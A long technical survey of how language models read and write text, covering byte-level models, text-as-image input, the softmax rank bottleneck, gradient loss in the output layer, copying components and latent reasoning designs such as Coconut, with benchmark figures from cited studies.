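Bolmo scores 19.1 points higher on letters and spelling than the original token-based model, but that model gained 15.0 points from the training data alone. The data included 75 million tokens of exercises such as spelling out a word or swapping its letters. These made up only 0.04% of the mix, and none of the exercise words appeared in the English test. Reading bytes accounts for at most the remaining 4.1 points, about a fifth of the gain.

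Without the exercises, converted models did not learn to spell within the short training run, even though they read bytes. Three other byte-level models of similar size, all trained from scratch, scored between 47% and 49%, below the original Olmo 3. They had probably seen much less text, so the comparison is better evidence of how far training can compensate for a tokenizer than of any weakness in reading bytes.

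The smaller Bolmo 1B allows a partial test of frozen weights. On CUTE, the spelling benchmark, the token-based original scored 27.5%. The converted model scored 28.8% after the first stage of conversion, which left the inner layers unchanged, and 60.0% after the second. A large gain in the first stage was unlikely, because that stage trains the new parts to imitate tokens. But the result gives no sign that the original layers could already spell and only needed letters as input.

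Most of the loss in mathematics also appears in the token-based control, so the conversion to bytes did not cause that part. The code results are mixed. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Bolmo's first attempt was correct less often than the original model's (40.6% against 49.0%), but Bolmo solved more problems when allowed 16 attempts (74.7% against 71.1%). Bolmo's attempts were more varied, but Minixhofer and colleagues tried only one sampling setting and do not conclude that bytes were the reason.

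Another experiment suggests that much of what a model learns doesn't depend on whether it reads tokens or bytes. The researchers subtracted the base Olmo 3 model's weights from those of a version that had learned to follow instructions through tokens, then added the difference to the matching layers of Bolmo. Without further training, Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, about the same as the token-based version's 66.9%. Bolmo's patches closely match Olmo's tokens, which probably helped.

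Bolmo is somewhat slower than Olmo 3, the model it was made from. On one high-end graphics processor, it generated about 125 bytes per second, compared with about 150 for Olmo 3, and took about 1 second instead of 0.8 to read 72,000 bytes. Bolmo becomes faster than Olmo 3 when its patches are longer than about 6.6 bytes, but it loses some accuracy. A token-based model can't lengthen its tokens as freely, because longer tokens require a larger vocabulary, and the output layer then needs more computation. For a model with a billion parameters, enlarging the vocabulary stopped being worthwhile somewhere between 200,000 and 400,000 tokens.

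BLT has a similar speed problem because it runs its decoder once for every byte. Kallini and colleagues trained a version that fills in up to 16 bytes at once. They estimate that it moves 87–92% less data between memory and processor than ordinary BLT, but it scored 37.1% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 41.2% for ordinary BLT. In another version, the small decoder drafts several bytes and the full model checks them, which cuts data movement by up to 77% relative to ordinary BLT without loss of quality. The estimates are based on how often the computer loads the weights, so actual running times may differ.

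### Comparisons at equal compute

Training both kinds of model from scratch gives bytes a fairer chance than conversion does. Researchers usually compare such models by bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts N bytes of text:

BPB = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | earlier text)

Here xᵢ is a byte, or a token for a token-based model, and N always counts bytes. Lower is better.

Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, trained two models with about 350 million parameters on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. One read fixed patches of four bytes, and the other used a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens. Their training compute differed by about 2%. The token-based model predicted text better, with 0.916 bits per byte against 0.963. After equal fine-tuning on tasks about letters, the byte-level model scored 53.7% and the token-based model scored 40.0%. On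 a test of factual recall, the byte-level model scored 7.0% and the token-based model scored 16.5%.

That last result may not hold for larger models. Bolmo also did worse on open trivia questions than the token-based control (56.8% against 63.1%), but two of the byte-level models trained from scratch scored 67.3% and 68.3%. Maliyawala and Lisal also ran each model only once, at one size, and found that the scoring method can reverse the outcome. On code, the token-based model did better (0.600 against 0.656, where lower is better), but its score worsened to 0.843 when they gave it longer passages than it had seen in training.

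The disadvantage of reading bytes seems to shrink with scale. In *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling*, Lee, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared byte-level and token-based versions of the ordinary Transformer, the standard architecture of language models, without patches. The byte-level model needed 7.9 times as much training compute as the token-based one to reach 1.0 bits per byte, but 2.3 times as much to reach 0.8, a better score. Extending the trend, they predict that the gap will close at about 1.3 × 10²² operations. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is roughly enough to train a model with 2 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which is small by current standards.

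Their largest runs used 2 × 10²¹ operations, so the meeting point is an extrapolation. Data from Meta suggest it lies further off. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained 1,308 models with different average token lengths. With 2 × 10²¹ operations, their best character-level model reached 0.903 bits per byte. By interpolation, their token-based models reached that score with about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, so the character-level model still needed about six times as many. The two studies used different texts and vocabularies, which may explain part of the disagreement.

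Lee and colleagues also studied how byte-level models catch up with token-level ones. The byte-level models were much more uncertain at the points where a tokenizer would have started a new token than within tokens. They had in effect learned to divide text as a tokenizer does. This seems to require reading in order. Among models that fill in masked text in any order, those using bytes needed about 34 times as much compute as those using tokens, and were predicted to catch up at 4.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

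Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, used a modified training method and extra embeddings for short runs of bytes, and found that byte-level Transformers consistently outperformed token-based ones as model size grew. *Zonkey* reports that H-Net, a byte-level model, beats a strong token-based Transformer when trained at scale with equal compute and data. Minixhofer and colleagues object that H-Net's comparison counted the lookup of input embeddings as a large multiplication, which overstated the token-based model's compute by up to 25%.

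These results do not mean that smaller units are always better. Limisiewicz and colleagues also varied BLT's average patch length from 1 to 12 bytes, and the best length, T*, depended on the training compute C:

T* = T₀ / C^δ, with T₀ = 18.2 and δ = 0.035

Because δ is small, ten times as much compute shortens the best patch by only about 8%. The best patch was 3.7 bytes long at 10²⁰ operations and 3.3 bytes at 2 × 10²¹, not much shorter than an ordinary token. So grouping letters is useful in itself, and a good tokenizer for English comes close to the best group size.

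For other languages, tokenizers are further from the best patch length. The same sentence takes about 2.6 times as many bytes in Hindi as in English. The best patch length for Hindi was 8.1 bytes, but popular tokenizers cut Hindi into much shorter pieces. A model that forms its own patches can adjust their length to the language.

### Text as an image

A model can also avoid the input tokenizer by reading a picture of the text. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) tested how few vectors are enough to store a page. Its encoder divides an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 4,096 small squares and represents each as a vector. One network processes these vectors, mostly by relating nearby squares. A compressor then reduces them to 256, and a second network relates those to one another across the whole page. A language model with 3 billion parameters receives the resulting vectors and writes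 out the text. The paper calls them vision tokens, but they are lists of continuous numbers and do not come from a vocabulary.

A smaller image of a page takes only 100 vectors. The model recovered the text with about 97% precision when the text had up to ten times as many tokens as the image had vectors. Precision fell to about 90% at 10 to 12 times as many and to about 60% at 20 times.

DeepSeek-OCR fits the text of about ten tokens into one position, which is good evidence that ordinary input wastes space. A token from gpt-oss-120b's vocabulary can carry at most log₂ 201,088 = 17.6 bits, yet it occupies a whole position in the network. The most obvious use of DeepSeek-OCR's compression is to store long contexts in fewer positions.

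Accurate transcription is much weaker evidence about reasoning. To transcribe a page, a model has to recover the words in order, but it doesn't have to compare two paragraphs or notice a contradiction. The language model can also guess some illegible words from context, so a high score on ordinary prose doesn't prove that the vectors preserved every word. At 97% accuracy, a 1,000-token page contains about 30 errors. Some are only differences in formatting, but a wrong digit could ruin a calculation. Wei and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept, and only conjecture that larger language models would handle such input well. A proper test would ask one model the same questions about the same documents, once as text and once as images.

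Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in an October 2025 post on X that perhaps all input to language models should be images, even when it starts out as text. Besides saving space, images preserve bold type, color and layout, and a model can easily relate every part of an image to every other part instead of reading from left to right. He also wanted to get rid of the tokenizer, which he called a separate, ugly stage that assigns completely different token numbers to characters that look identical. He would keep text as the output, because it was less clear how a model could produce pixels or why that would be desirable.

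Some of these advantages don't require pixels, since a network can also read text tokens in both directions if its developers allow it. Treating identical-looking characters alike, like XGLM's conversion of decorative letters, hides differences that matter to a computer, such as the one between a Latin and a Cyrillic "a" in a web address. An image encoder also has its own fixed segmentation, since it cuts the page into squares regardless of where words begin.

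The essay *People See Text, But LLM Not* makes a similar case based on how people read. The models in Altıntaş and colleagues' comparison kept most of their accuracy when English text contained typing errors, so the essay goes too far in claiming that token-based models treat "t3xt" and "text" as unrelated. The essay also cites a translation system from 2021 that read text as images, matched conventional systems in quality and handled corrupted input much better. Another system it describes, PIXAR, also writes its output as pixels and performs at about the level of GPT-2.

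### The output is still a sequence of symbols

Apart from rare cases like PIXAR, these models change how text enters the network much more than how it leaves. DeepSeek-OCR writes ordinary tokens. Bolmo scores 512 symbols, picks one and feeds it back, as other models do with larger vocabularies. Minixhofer and colleagues note that the name "tokenizer-free" is inaccurate, because UTF-8 is a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 256. Each choice among 512 symbols carries at most 9 bits, about half the maximum for a gpt-oss-120b token, and the model makes up for this by taking more steps.

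Byte-level models therefore address most of the complaints about segmentation. They expose the letters in a word, suit more languages, and should have less trouble with prompts that stop in the middle of a word. They give much less support to the broader claim that models know more than their interface lets them use. Bolmo gained little outside spelling. Where byte-level models trained from scratch beat token-based ones, they have so far done so by predicting better for the same compute, not by doing kinds of tasks that tokens had made impossible.

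## How the output layer turns internal states into words

A byte-level model chooses among a few hundred symbols, and its hidden states usually contain more numbers than that. In a model that writes tokens, V is usually much larger than D. With the token vectors w_v as the rows of a table W, the output layer's calculation is:

z = W h, p = softmax(z)

The mismatch between V and D limits which distributions a model can produce, and some researchers think it also makes models learn more slowly.

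### Four tokens and two numbers

Suppose that D is 2 and the vocabulary contains only "king", "queen", "man" and "woman". Chang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word*, use these words as an example because their vectors form a parallelogram. In the simplest version, the first number is 1 for royal words and the second is 1 for female words:

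w_king = (1, 0), w_queen = (1, 1), w_man = (0, 0), w_woman = (0, 1)

Three different contexts might then give these scores:

| Hidden state h | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 4) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (3, −2) | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

In every row, the score for "queen" is the sum of the scores for "king" and "woman", and the score for "man" is 0. The "king" and "woman" columns therefore determine the whole table, and would still do so if we added a million more contexts. The number of independent columns in a table is its rank, so this table has rank 2.

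The same argument works for any size. If H contains the hidden states of C contexts, one per row, the table of all scores is L = H Wᵀ. This is the product of a C × D matrix and a D × V matrix, so its rank is at most D. Taking the logarithm of the softmax subtracts the same number from every score in a row, which can raise the rank by at most 1. For gpt-oss-120b, where D is 2,880, the log-probabilities have rank at most 2,881, while an unrestricted table could have rank 201,088.

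To see why this matters, consider the text "The play has two characters, a king and a woman. The first to speak is the". A sensible model would give "king" and "woman" about 50% each. But in the toy model, the scores for "king" and "woman" always add up to the same total as those for "queen" and "man", so:

p(king) · p(woman) = p(queen) · p(man)

If "king" and "woman" are equally likely, neither can have a probability above 25%. Different vectors could remove this limit but would create another, because however four tokens are placed in a plane, either some pair can't be the two most likely or some token can never be the most likely. A third number per token would solve the problem for these four, but real vocabularies have many more tokens than their vectors have dimensions.

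Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) named this limit in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. They proved that if the log-probabilities of real language have a rank above D + 1, no choice of weights can match them in every context. They hypothesized that real language has such a high rank, which is plausible but hard to test because nobody can observe the true distribution. The limit on the model's side is certain, and researchers have used it to work out D for a commercial model from the token probabilities it returned to users, as the forum post *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs* explains.

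### What the rank limit allows

A model usually needs to get only a few likely tokens right, and the rank limit hardly restricts those. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) prove that even with D = 2, a model can give the most likely token a probability as close to the true one as desired. They place the V token vectors at different points on a circle and point h at the most likely token's vector. When h has length 0, every token gets a probability of 1/V. As h gets longer, the most likely token's probability rises toward 1. Its true probability lies between these values, so some length of h produces it.

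This construction shows what is possible in principle, but it isn't practical. With 201,088 evenly spaced tokens, h would need a length of about 10 billion for the right token to score 5 points higher than its neighbors. The construction also controls only one token's probability, and the runners-up are always that token's neighbors on the circle.

*The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) extends the result to the m most likely tokens. Since h contains D free numbers, one can generally choose it to assign any desired scores to as many as D tokens. The difficulty is keeping the scores of all other tokens lower. Basri and Jacobs prove that even a random W allows this for fairly large m, and their experiments with random and trained matrices support this. They also derive an upper limit on how many probabilities any trained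 W can set.

A model still can't set all V probabilities independently, and it can't produce certain combinations of likely tokens whose vectors are closely related, as in the king and woman example. A few tokens might never be able to rank as the most likely, although Godey and Artzi cite work that found this to be rare in practice. Most of the remaining error is in the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which software often removes before sampling. If a question has one right answer, this limit doesn't explain a model's failure to give it.

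*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure* (2025) reports that low-dimensional structure persists in the scores for longer sequences, even though the model computes a new h for every token, which might be expected to remove the restriction. This is a further finding about how language models behave, because the proof above covers only the next token.

An output layer can also fail at a task that its rank easily allows. *The Unembedding Bottleneck* (Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues) traced how models handle counting problems with single-digit answers. A probe could read the correct count from the final layer, but the rows of W for the digit tokens were at right angles to the directions that encoded it, so the count had no effect on those tokens' scores. The researchers raised counting accuracy by up to 80% across six models by adjusting W, which changed only about 0.001% of a model's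 parameters. V and D stayed the same, so the layer's rank was already high enough to express the answer.

This is one of the clearest cases of a model computing information that its output layer doesn't use. It also suggests an easy fix, at least when researchers know which information is missing and have the right answers to train on.

### Does the output layer slow down training?

Godey and Artzi think the more serious harm occurs during training. After each prediction, training software calculates how the scores should change to make the correct token more likely. This gradient, g_z, has one number per token: p(v) for each wrong token and p(v) − 1 for the correct one. To adjust the layers below, the software converts it into a gradient for the hidden state:

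g_h = Wᵀ g_z

This turns V numbers into D numbers. Any part of g_z at right angles to all D columns of W disappears. Godey and Artzi found that 95–99% of the gradient's norm, or length, was lost this way in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families.

The lost and surviving parts of the gradient are at right angles, so their lengths combine by the Pythagorean theorem and these percentages don't add up to 100%. When the lost part is 95% as long as the full gradient, the surviving part is √(1 − 0.95²) = 31% as long. When the lost part is 99% as long, the surviving part is 14% as long. This fits Godey and Artzi's other measurement, a cosine similarity of mostly 0.1 to 0.3 between the full gradient and the surviving part. The loss is large, but it mainly reflects the shape of W. *Copy-Paste Language Models*, a later paper by the same two researchers, reports that a random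 matrix of the same shape would lose about as much.

To find out whether this affects learning, they trained eight models with 2 billion parameters, each on 11 billion tokens of text. All had six layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The models differed only in the output layer, which compressed the hidden state to D numbers, with D between 32 and 4,096, and computed the scores from those. The table shows the average accuracy on six benchmarks.

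| D | V/D | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,536 | 42.0% |
| 64 | 768 | 45.2% |
| 128 | 384 | 46.3% |
| 256 | 192 | 49.1% |
| 512 | 96 | 49.2% |
| 1,024 | 48 | 50.4% |
| 2,048 | 24 | 50.5% |
| 4,096 | 12 | 50.8% |

The model with the widest output layer (D = 4,096) needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the narrowest (D = 32) reached after 11 billion, so it learned 16 times faster. But most of the benchmark gain came from the first few doublings of D. Widening the layer from 32 to 256 added 7.0 points, and widening it from 256 to 4,096 added 1.7. In gpt-oss-120b, the vocabulary is about 70 times D, a ratio between those of the tested models with D = 512 and D = 1,024. If this ratio is what matters, an ordinary model loses far less than the 16-fold figure suggests, although validation loss kept improving noticeably up to the largest D.

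Godey and Artzi also invented a language, SpamLang, that should be easy for a model. Each sequence is one randomly chosen symbol repeated to the end, so the model only has to repeat what it just read. They prove that a D of 2 is enough to do this. They trained models with a D of 576 and 106 million parameters besides the embeddings, and varied V from 1,024 to 131,072. The models learned the rule when the vocabulary was small, but with the largest vocabulary, none of the learning rates they tried worked properly, and the output was a jumble of symbols. Since the models could have represented the solution, Godey and Artzi attribute the failure to the compressed gradient.

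If this is right, the output layer would make models learn less from the same text. That would limit any model trained this way, including one that kept learning after release, but it would not mean that a finished model knows things it can't express.

### Is lost gradient lost learning?

The lost part of the gradient corresponds to changes in the scores that no change in h could produce with the current W. So g_h is the exact gradient for the hidden state, and a small step against it reduces the loss faster than any other step in h of the same size. Godey and Artzi found that changing the scores directly reduces the loss far more than changing them through h. But a model that could adjust every score independently would memorize its training text. It has to compute scores from a shared hidden state to apply what it learned to new text.

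Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, adds that the missing part of the gradient still trains the output layer itself, because the gradient for W, g_z hᵀ, uses all V numbers. When Murugan removed the supposedly lost part from the updates to W in a very small byte-level model, the validation loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89, so training was clearly using that part.

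Murugan also separated two effects that Godey and Artzi's experiment combines. A narrower output layer sends back a poorer gradient and also restricts the distributions the model can produce. He kept the full output layer for predictions and simplified only the gradient it returned. In a model with a D of 96 and a vocabulary of 8,192, halving the rank of the gradient raised the loss by 0.059, while halving the rank of the layer itself raised it by 0.180. The gradient alone therefore accounted for about a third of the increase. In his smaller byte-level model, the share was between 44% and 69%.

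These results cast doubt on the size of the gradient's effect but show that it exists. Murugan's largest model has 2.26 million parameters, almost a thousand times fewer than Godey and Artzi's, so the shares may be quite different in larger models. Both studies also made the channel narrower than in an ordinary model, so they show that removing directions is harmful but don't show that adding the missing ones would help.

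Murugan has a simpler explanation for SpamLang. Godey and Artzi calculated that each symbol should occur about 300 times in training, even with the largest vocabulary. But each sequence repeats one symbol 64 times, so a model sees only about 4.9 separate sequences per symbol. Murugan tested this explanation with a small model that had to learn a fixed partner for each symbol. The model got 100% right with 128 separate examples per symbol, but only 26.6% with two examples each repeated 64 times.

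However, learning arbitrary partners is a different task from repeating symbols. A model has to learn each partner separately, but it could in principle learn a general rule for repeating any symbol, which would take few examples of each. Too few examples may well explain the SpamLang failure, but Murugan's test doesn't prove it.

In another test, he took a model with 256 output symbols and added as many as 3,840 more that were never the right answer. The model's loss barely changed. This is weak evidence against a gradient bottleneck, because a model quickly learns to give such symbols a probability near 0. The gradient for a wrong symbol equals its probability, so the added symbols soon contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

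The most direct test is to deliver the missing signal to the lower layers and see whether training improves. Godey and Artzi tried three simple remedies, including an extra penalty for misaligned updates, and all three slowed training. Murugan tried several additional routes for the gradient, and none reliably beat ordinary training with a well-chosen learning rate.

### Mixing several distributions

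Yang and colleagues proposed a remedy for the rank limit in their original paper. Their mixture of softmaxes computes several distributions from one hidden state and averages them, and the rank limit doesn't apply to the average. For example, one distribution can favor "king" and another "woman", so that the average gives each word about 50%.

*Onóna* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these designs in models with about 142 million parameters. A mixture of two softmaxes did worse than the standard layer, raising the loss by 0.017. The paper's own design, onóna, uses two tables of token vectors instead of one, computes a distribution from each, and mixes the distributions in proportions that depend on the current token. It reduced the loss by 0.020, but it had 27% more parameters and trained 31% more slowly. At 1 billion parameters, onóna reduced the loss by only 0.006 to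 0.009 in three architectures and raised it by 0.027 in a fourth. Luo and colleagues trained each model only once, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. If the rank limit were a major obstacle for larger models, loosening it should have produced bigger gains.

The standard layer in this comparison used one table for both input embeddings and output, which is common in small models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) finds that the output layer's gradients dominate this shared table early in training, which makes it less useful to the first layers. But in Luo and colleagues' test, using separate tables raised the loss by 0.006.

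A more radical change is to stop scoring the whole vocabulary. *MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) gives each token a short code, such as 12, 40, 56 for "cat", and the model predicts the code one number at a time. The main purpose is to let the vocabulary grow without adding parameters. At 1 billion parameters, the version with four-number codes beat a standard model of similar total size on eight of ten benchmarks. At 100 million, the standard model won on seven of ten. The advantage at the larger size is promising, but the experiment doesn't show whether it comes from a better output layer or from the way tokens share vectors at the input.

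### Copying from the context

*Copy-Paste Language Models* proposes adding a second route from the hidden state to the next token. About 60% of the tokens in a common training collection have already appeared within the preceding 4,000 or so tokens. A standard model has to find such a token with attention and then select it again from the whole vocabulary. The new component can point to it directly:

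1. It compares the current hidden state with those at earlier positions and gives each position a weight. The weights add up to 1.
2. It adds up the weights of all positions that contain the same token, which gives a distribution p_copy over the tokens in the context.
3. It mixes this with the output layer's distribution, p_LM:

p(v) = (1 − λ) · p_LM(v) + λ · p_copy(v)

The model computes a new λ at each step, so it learns when to copy. In the text about the play, it could put half the weight on the position of "king" and half on the position of "woman". The fixed vectors in W no longer affect this choice, because the comparison uses hidden states that depend on the context.

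Godey and Artzi trained models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. At the largest size, models with the copying component and ordinary attention reached the final loss of their standard counterparts 1.25 times faster. Models whose attention covered only the last 256 tokens did so twice as fast, but copying also gives these models access to text before that window. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose by 0.4 to 0.9 points. After fine-tuning, the average on mathematics, code and instruction following rose by 1.2 to 5.1 points. The component slowed training by only about 3%.

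The new models also solved SpamLang with vocabularies of up to 512,000 symbols, where standard models reached 34% accuracy. This doesn't settle the dispute with Murugan, because copying would help whether the original problem was the gradient or too few examples. A model that copies by pointing to a position doesn't need to learn anything about the individual symbol.

Godey and Artzi tested the gradient's role more directly in two further experiments. In the first, they kept the copying component but blocked its gradient from reaching the lower layers. The improvement in loss shrank from 0.031 to 0.008, so about three quarters of it depended on that gradient. In the second, copying brought no gain to byte-level models trained with only 257 symbols and a D of 576, where the output layer loses none of the gradient.

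Both results fit the idea that the standard output layer holds back training, but they have other possible explanations. Blocking the gradient also prevents the hidden states from adapting to the comparisons that copying requires, and copying may be easy enough for byte-level models without help. The new models also predicted tokens better when they were hardly copying, which suggests that the lower layers had learned more. A richer gradient could explain this, but so could having more capacity left over from copying. On one test of copying, the new models used 4 attention heads (separate units within the attention layers), while standard models used 13 to 15.

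## Thinking by writing, one token at a time

The software picks a token from the output layer's distribution and feeds it back to the model as the next input. A model that reasons in writing passes its intermediate results through this loop hundreds or thousands of times before it answers. Since 2024, researchers have built models that also feed hidden states back into the network, on the theory that one token can't hold everything the model has computed.

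### How much a token can carry

The usual argument compares the number of bits in a token with the number in a hidden state. A choice among 200,000 tokens carries at most log₂ 200,000 = 17.6 bits. A hidden state of 8,192 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, occupies 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits. By this count, the hidden state is about 7,400 times as large as the token that replaces it.

Both numbers are upper limits. Text is predictable, so most tokens carry much less than 17.6 bits. At the 0.9 bits per byte that small models reach, an English token of 4.57 bytes carries about 4 bits of new information. Hidden states also hold much less than their storage suggests. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, a paper on compressing the output of software tools into vectors, gives a formula for their capacity. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) counts how many different messages m vectors could distinguish,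 which in bits comes to:

m · d · log₂ B

Here d is the number of coordinates that carry information, and B is the number of values per coordinate that the network can tell apart. As a hypothetical example, if only 500 of the 8,192 coordinates carried information and the network could distinguish four values in each, one vector would hold 1,000 bits instead of 131,072. Nobody has shown that a network can use all 65,536 values that 16 bits allow. The formula's result is still an upper limit, because one network has to write the information into the vector and another has to read it out.

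The same gap between capacity and use exists for tokens. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) calculates that the facts an agent had to remember in its benchmark amount to 110 to 281 bits, which would fit into 7 to 17 tokens. A model may not be able to read such a dense code, so the paper separately measures how many tokens per fact a reader needs.

In an ordinary model, the weights and the tokens so far determine every hidden state, so the network could recompute any state from the text. In that sense, the comparison is wrong to suggest that the rest of the hidden state is lost. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) proves a more general result about text generators that keep k bits of private memory between steps. The probabilities of the next output can be computed from the visible text alone, with an amount of computation roughly proportional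 to the number of possible memory states, 2ᵏ. For 10 bits, that is about 1,000 states, but for thousands of bits, the amount of computation guaranteed to be enough is far too large to be practical. A model that passes on only a token therefore loses finished computation, and repeating it could take a lot of work.

### The return path

A model doesn't have to repeat most of this computation, because attention can read earlier results from the key-value cache. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trace the bottleneck in the loop to these cached results, which they call "depth-frozen" because only higher layers can read them.

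Suppose layer 20 of gpt-oss-120b's 36 layers works out "spider" from a description of webs, but the model recalls facts about animals in layer 12. At the next position, only the layers above 20 can use "spider", unless the model has written it as a token, which all 36 layers can process. The cache doesn't store the output of the top layer, which has had the most processing.

This restriction makes training fast, because software can process all positions of a training text at once, layer by layer. Wang and colleagues argue that it has no benefit during generation, when the model produces its tokens one by one anyway. Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times for each token, also avoid the restriction.

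Feeding the top-layer state back to the bottom preserves more information at each step than feeding back only a token, but it does not allow longer chains of computation. With T tokens and L layers, a chain can pass through about T × L layers in either design. If the argument is right, the extra information should help little with a result like "spider", which fits into one token, and more with results that are hard to put into words.

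### Coconut

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known early design, Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". A special token after the question switches the model to latent mode, where the software skips the output layer and uses the last hidden state as the next input, in place of a token's embedding. After a fixed number of these steps, another special token switches the model back to text, and it writes its answer.

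Nobody knows what a good latent step looks like, so training starts from written reasoning and gradually removes it. Latent steps replace the first sentence of the reasoning in the first stage, the first two sentences in the second stage, and so on. The model gets feedback only on how well it predicts the text that follows, so it learns to make latent steps that help with that prediction.

Hao and colleagues tested this on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they built from invented categories. In a simple puzzle of this type, Rex is a dax, every dax is both a wug and a fep, and every fep is a toma, and the model has to work out whether Rex is a toma or a blick. A model that reasons in writing has to choose between "wug" and "fep" first, and may follow the wrong one, whereas a vector could represent both. They found that the latent steps gave weight to several possible next categories, and interpreted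 this as a search that explores many paths at once.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) lists the original scores, all for GPT-2. On ProsQA, a test designed to require search, Coconut scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning and 76.7% for answering immediately. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Coconut's reasoning was shorter than written reasoning but less accurate, scoring 34.1% compared with 42.9%. Answering immediately scored 16.5%.

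### Keeping the token and adding the hidden state

The full-bandwidth transformer, the design that Wang and colleagues propose, still writes a token at every step. It combines the token's embedding, e, with the previous top-layer state, h, and uses the result as the next input, u:

u = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

W_H and W_G are learned D × D matrices. The function σ turns each entry into a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token controls how much of each part gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation for each token.

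Training is harder, because each input now depends on the hidden state one position earlier. Computing these in order would make training on long texts very slow. Wang and colleagues approximate the result with several passes:

1. The network processes the whole text in the ordinary way, with all positions in parallel.
2. The software shifts the resulting top-layer states one position to the right and combines them with the token embeddings.
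3. The network processes the text again with these combined inputs, still in parallel. For a third pass, the software repeats the shift with the new states.

The network learns to predict the next token in every pass, so it can also work without the feedback. Most of the training uses only the first pass (75% in one version, with 22% using two passes and 3% using three). That version stayed stable over 30 passes, but without the three-pass training, the feedback became unstable when it ran for longer than in training.

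The models had 1 billion parameters and trained on up to 400 billion tokens. Because the weights work with or without the feedback, Wang and colleagues could turn it on and off in the same model. The table shows their results for an instruction-tuned model that had spent a quarter of its initial training on three passes. In the third column, the model also read the prompt a second time with feedback. The last two columns show standard models.

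| Test | Closed | Open | Open, prompt read twice | Standard, 400 billion tokens | Standard, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.1% | 70.7% | 73.1% | 68.4% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 49.0% | 48.8% | 46.4% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval | 45.7% | 46.4% | 48.8% | 44.9% | 50.0% |
| MBPP | 40.2% | 41.4% | 42.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |

MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, and MBPP and HumanEval are programming tests. With the channel closed, the model was about as good as a standard model trained on the same amount of text, so the unusual training had neither improved nor damaged it for ordinary use. Opening the channel raised the average over the four tests from 49.9% to 51.9%, and the second reading of the prompt raised it to 53.3%. The gain from opening the channel is some of the best evidence that the return path limits a model, because the weights are identical and writing each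 token takes almost the same computation. The gain from the second reading is weaker evidence because that reading doubles the computation used on the prompt.

The gains are modest, however. The 3.6-point gain on MATH-500 amounts to 18 problems, and in a version with less three-pass training, opening the channel lowered that score slightly. Wang and colleagues estimate that the benefit is roughly that of training on 1.5 times as many tokens. The extra passes also made this model's training take about 1.5 times as much computation, equivalent to an ordinary run on 600 billion tokens. By that estimate, a developer saves little computation but needs less text, which could matter if good text becomes scarce. It is unknown whether the same holds for larger models.

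Saving only the text of a conversation loses the hidden states that the model fed back, so Wang and colleagues also tested whether a few parallel passes over the text could restore the key-value cache. On four solutions to math problems, averaging 420 tokens, three passes recovered the cache with an error of about 1.2%, and the model's most likely next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. In these cases, the open channel saved the model from repeating computation but carried little that the model couldn't recover from its own text in a few parallel passes.

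*Recycler* (ByteDance, October 2026) uses a similar design, passing the token's embedding and the previous hidden state through a small adapter into the next step. ByteDance reports that the resulting models beat others with two to three times as many parameters, with the largest gains in mathematics and reasoning. Adding the adapter early in training worked best, but adding it later also helped.

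ByteDance got the idea from a small component that some models use to predict an extra token ahead. The component receives the main network's hidden state and has only about 2% of that network's parameters, yet it predicts text about as well as a separate model with 25%. This shows that the hidden state contains the results of a lot of useful computation. It is weaker evidence for feeding that state back to the main network, which already has many of the same results in its cache. The comparison with larger models is more relevant, and if it holds across tasks, the benefit is considerably larger than the one Wang and colleagues measured.

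### Agents that switch between words and vectors

Coconut can't use a search engine or run code during its latent steps, because tools expect text. Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, trained models that write text for tool calls and final answers and use latent steps for some of the reasoning in between. The model enters latent mode by writing a special token. A small adapter then turns each hidden state into the next input:

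e = h + W₂ σ(W₁ h)

The adapter learns to produce a vector close to the embedding of the word at the same position in a written version of the reasoning. When the vector is closer to the embedding of an exit token than to any other, the model returns to text. The key-value cache keeps the latent steps available across later tool calls.

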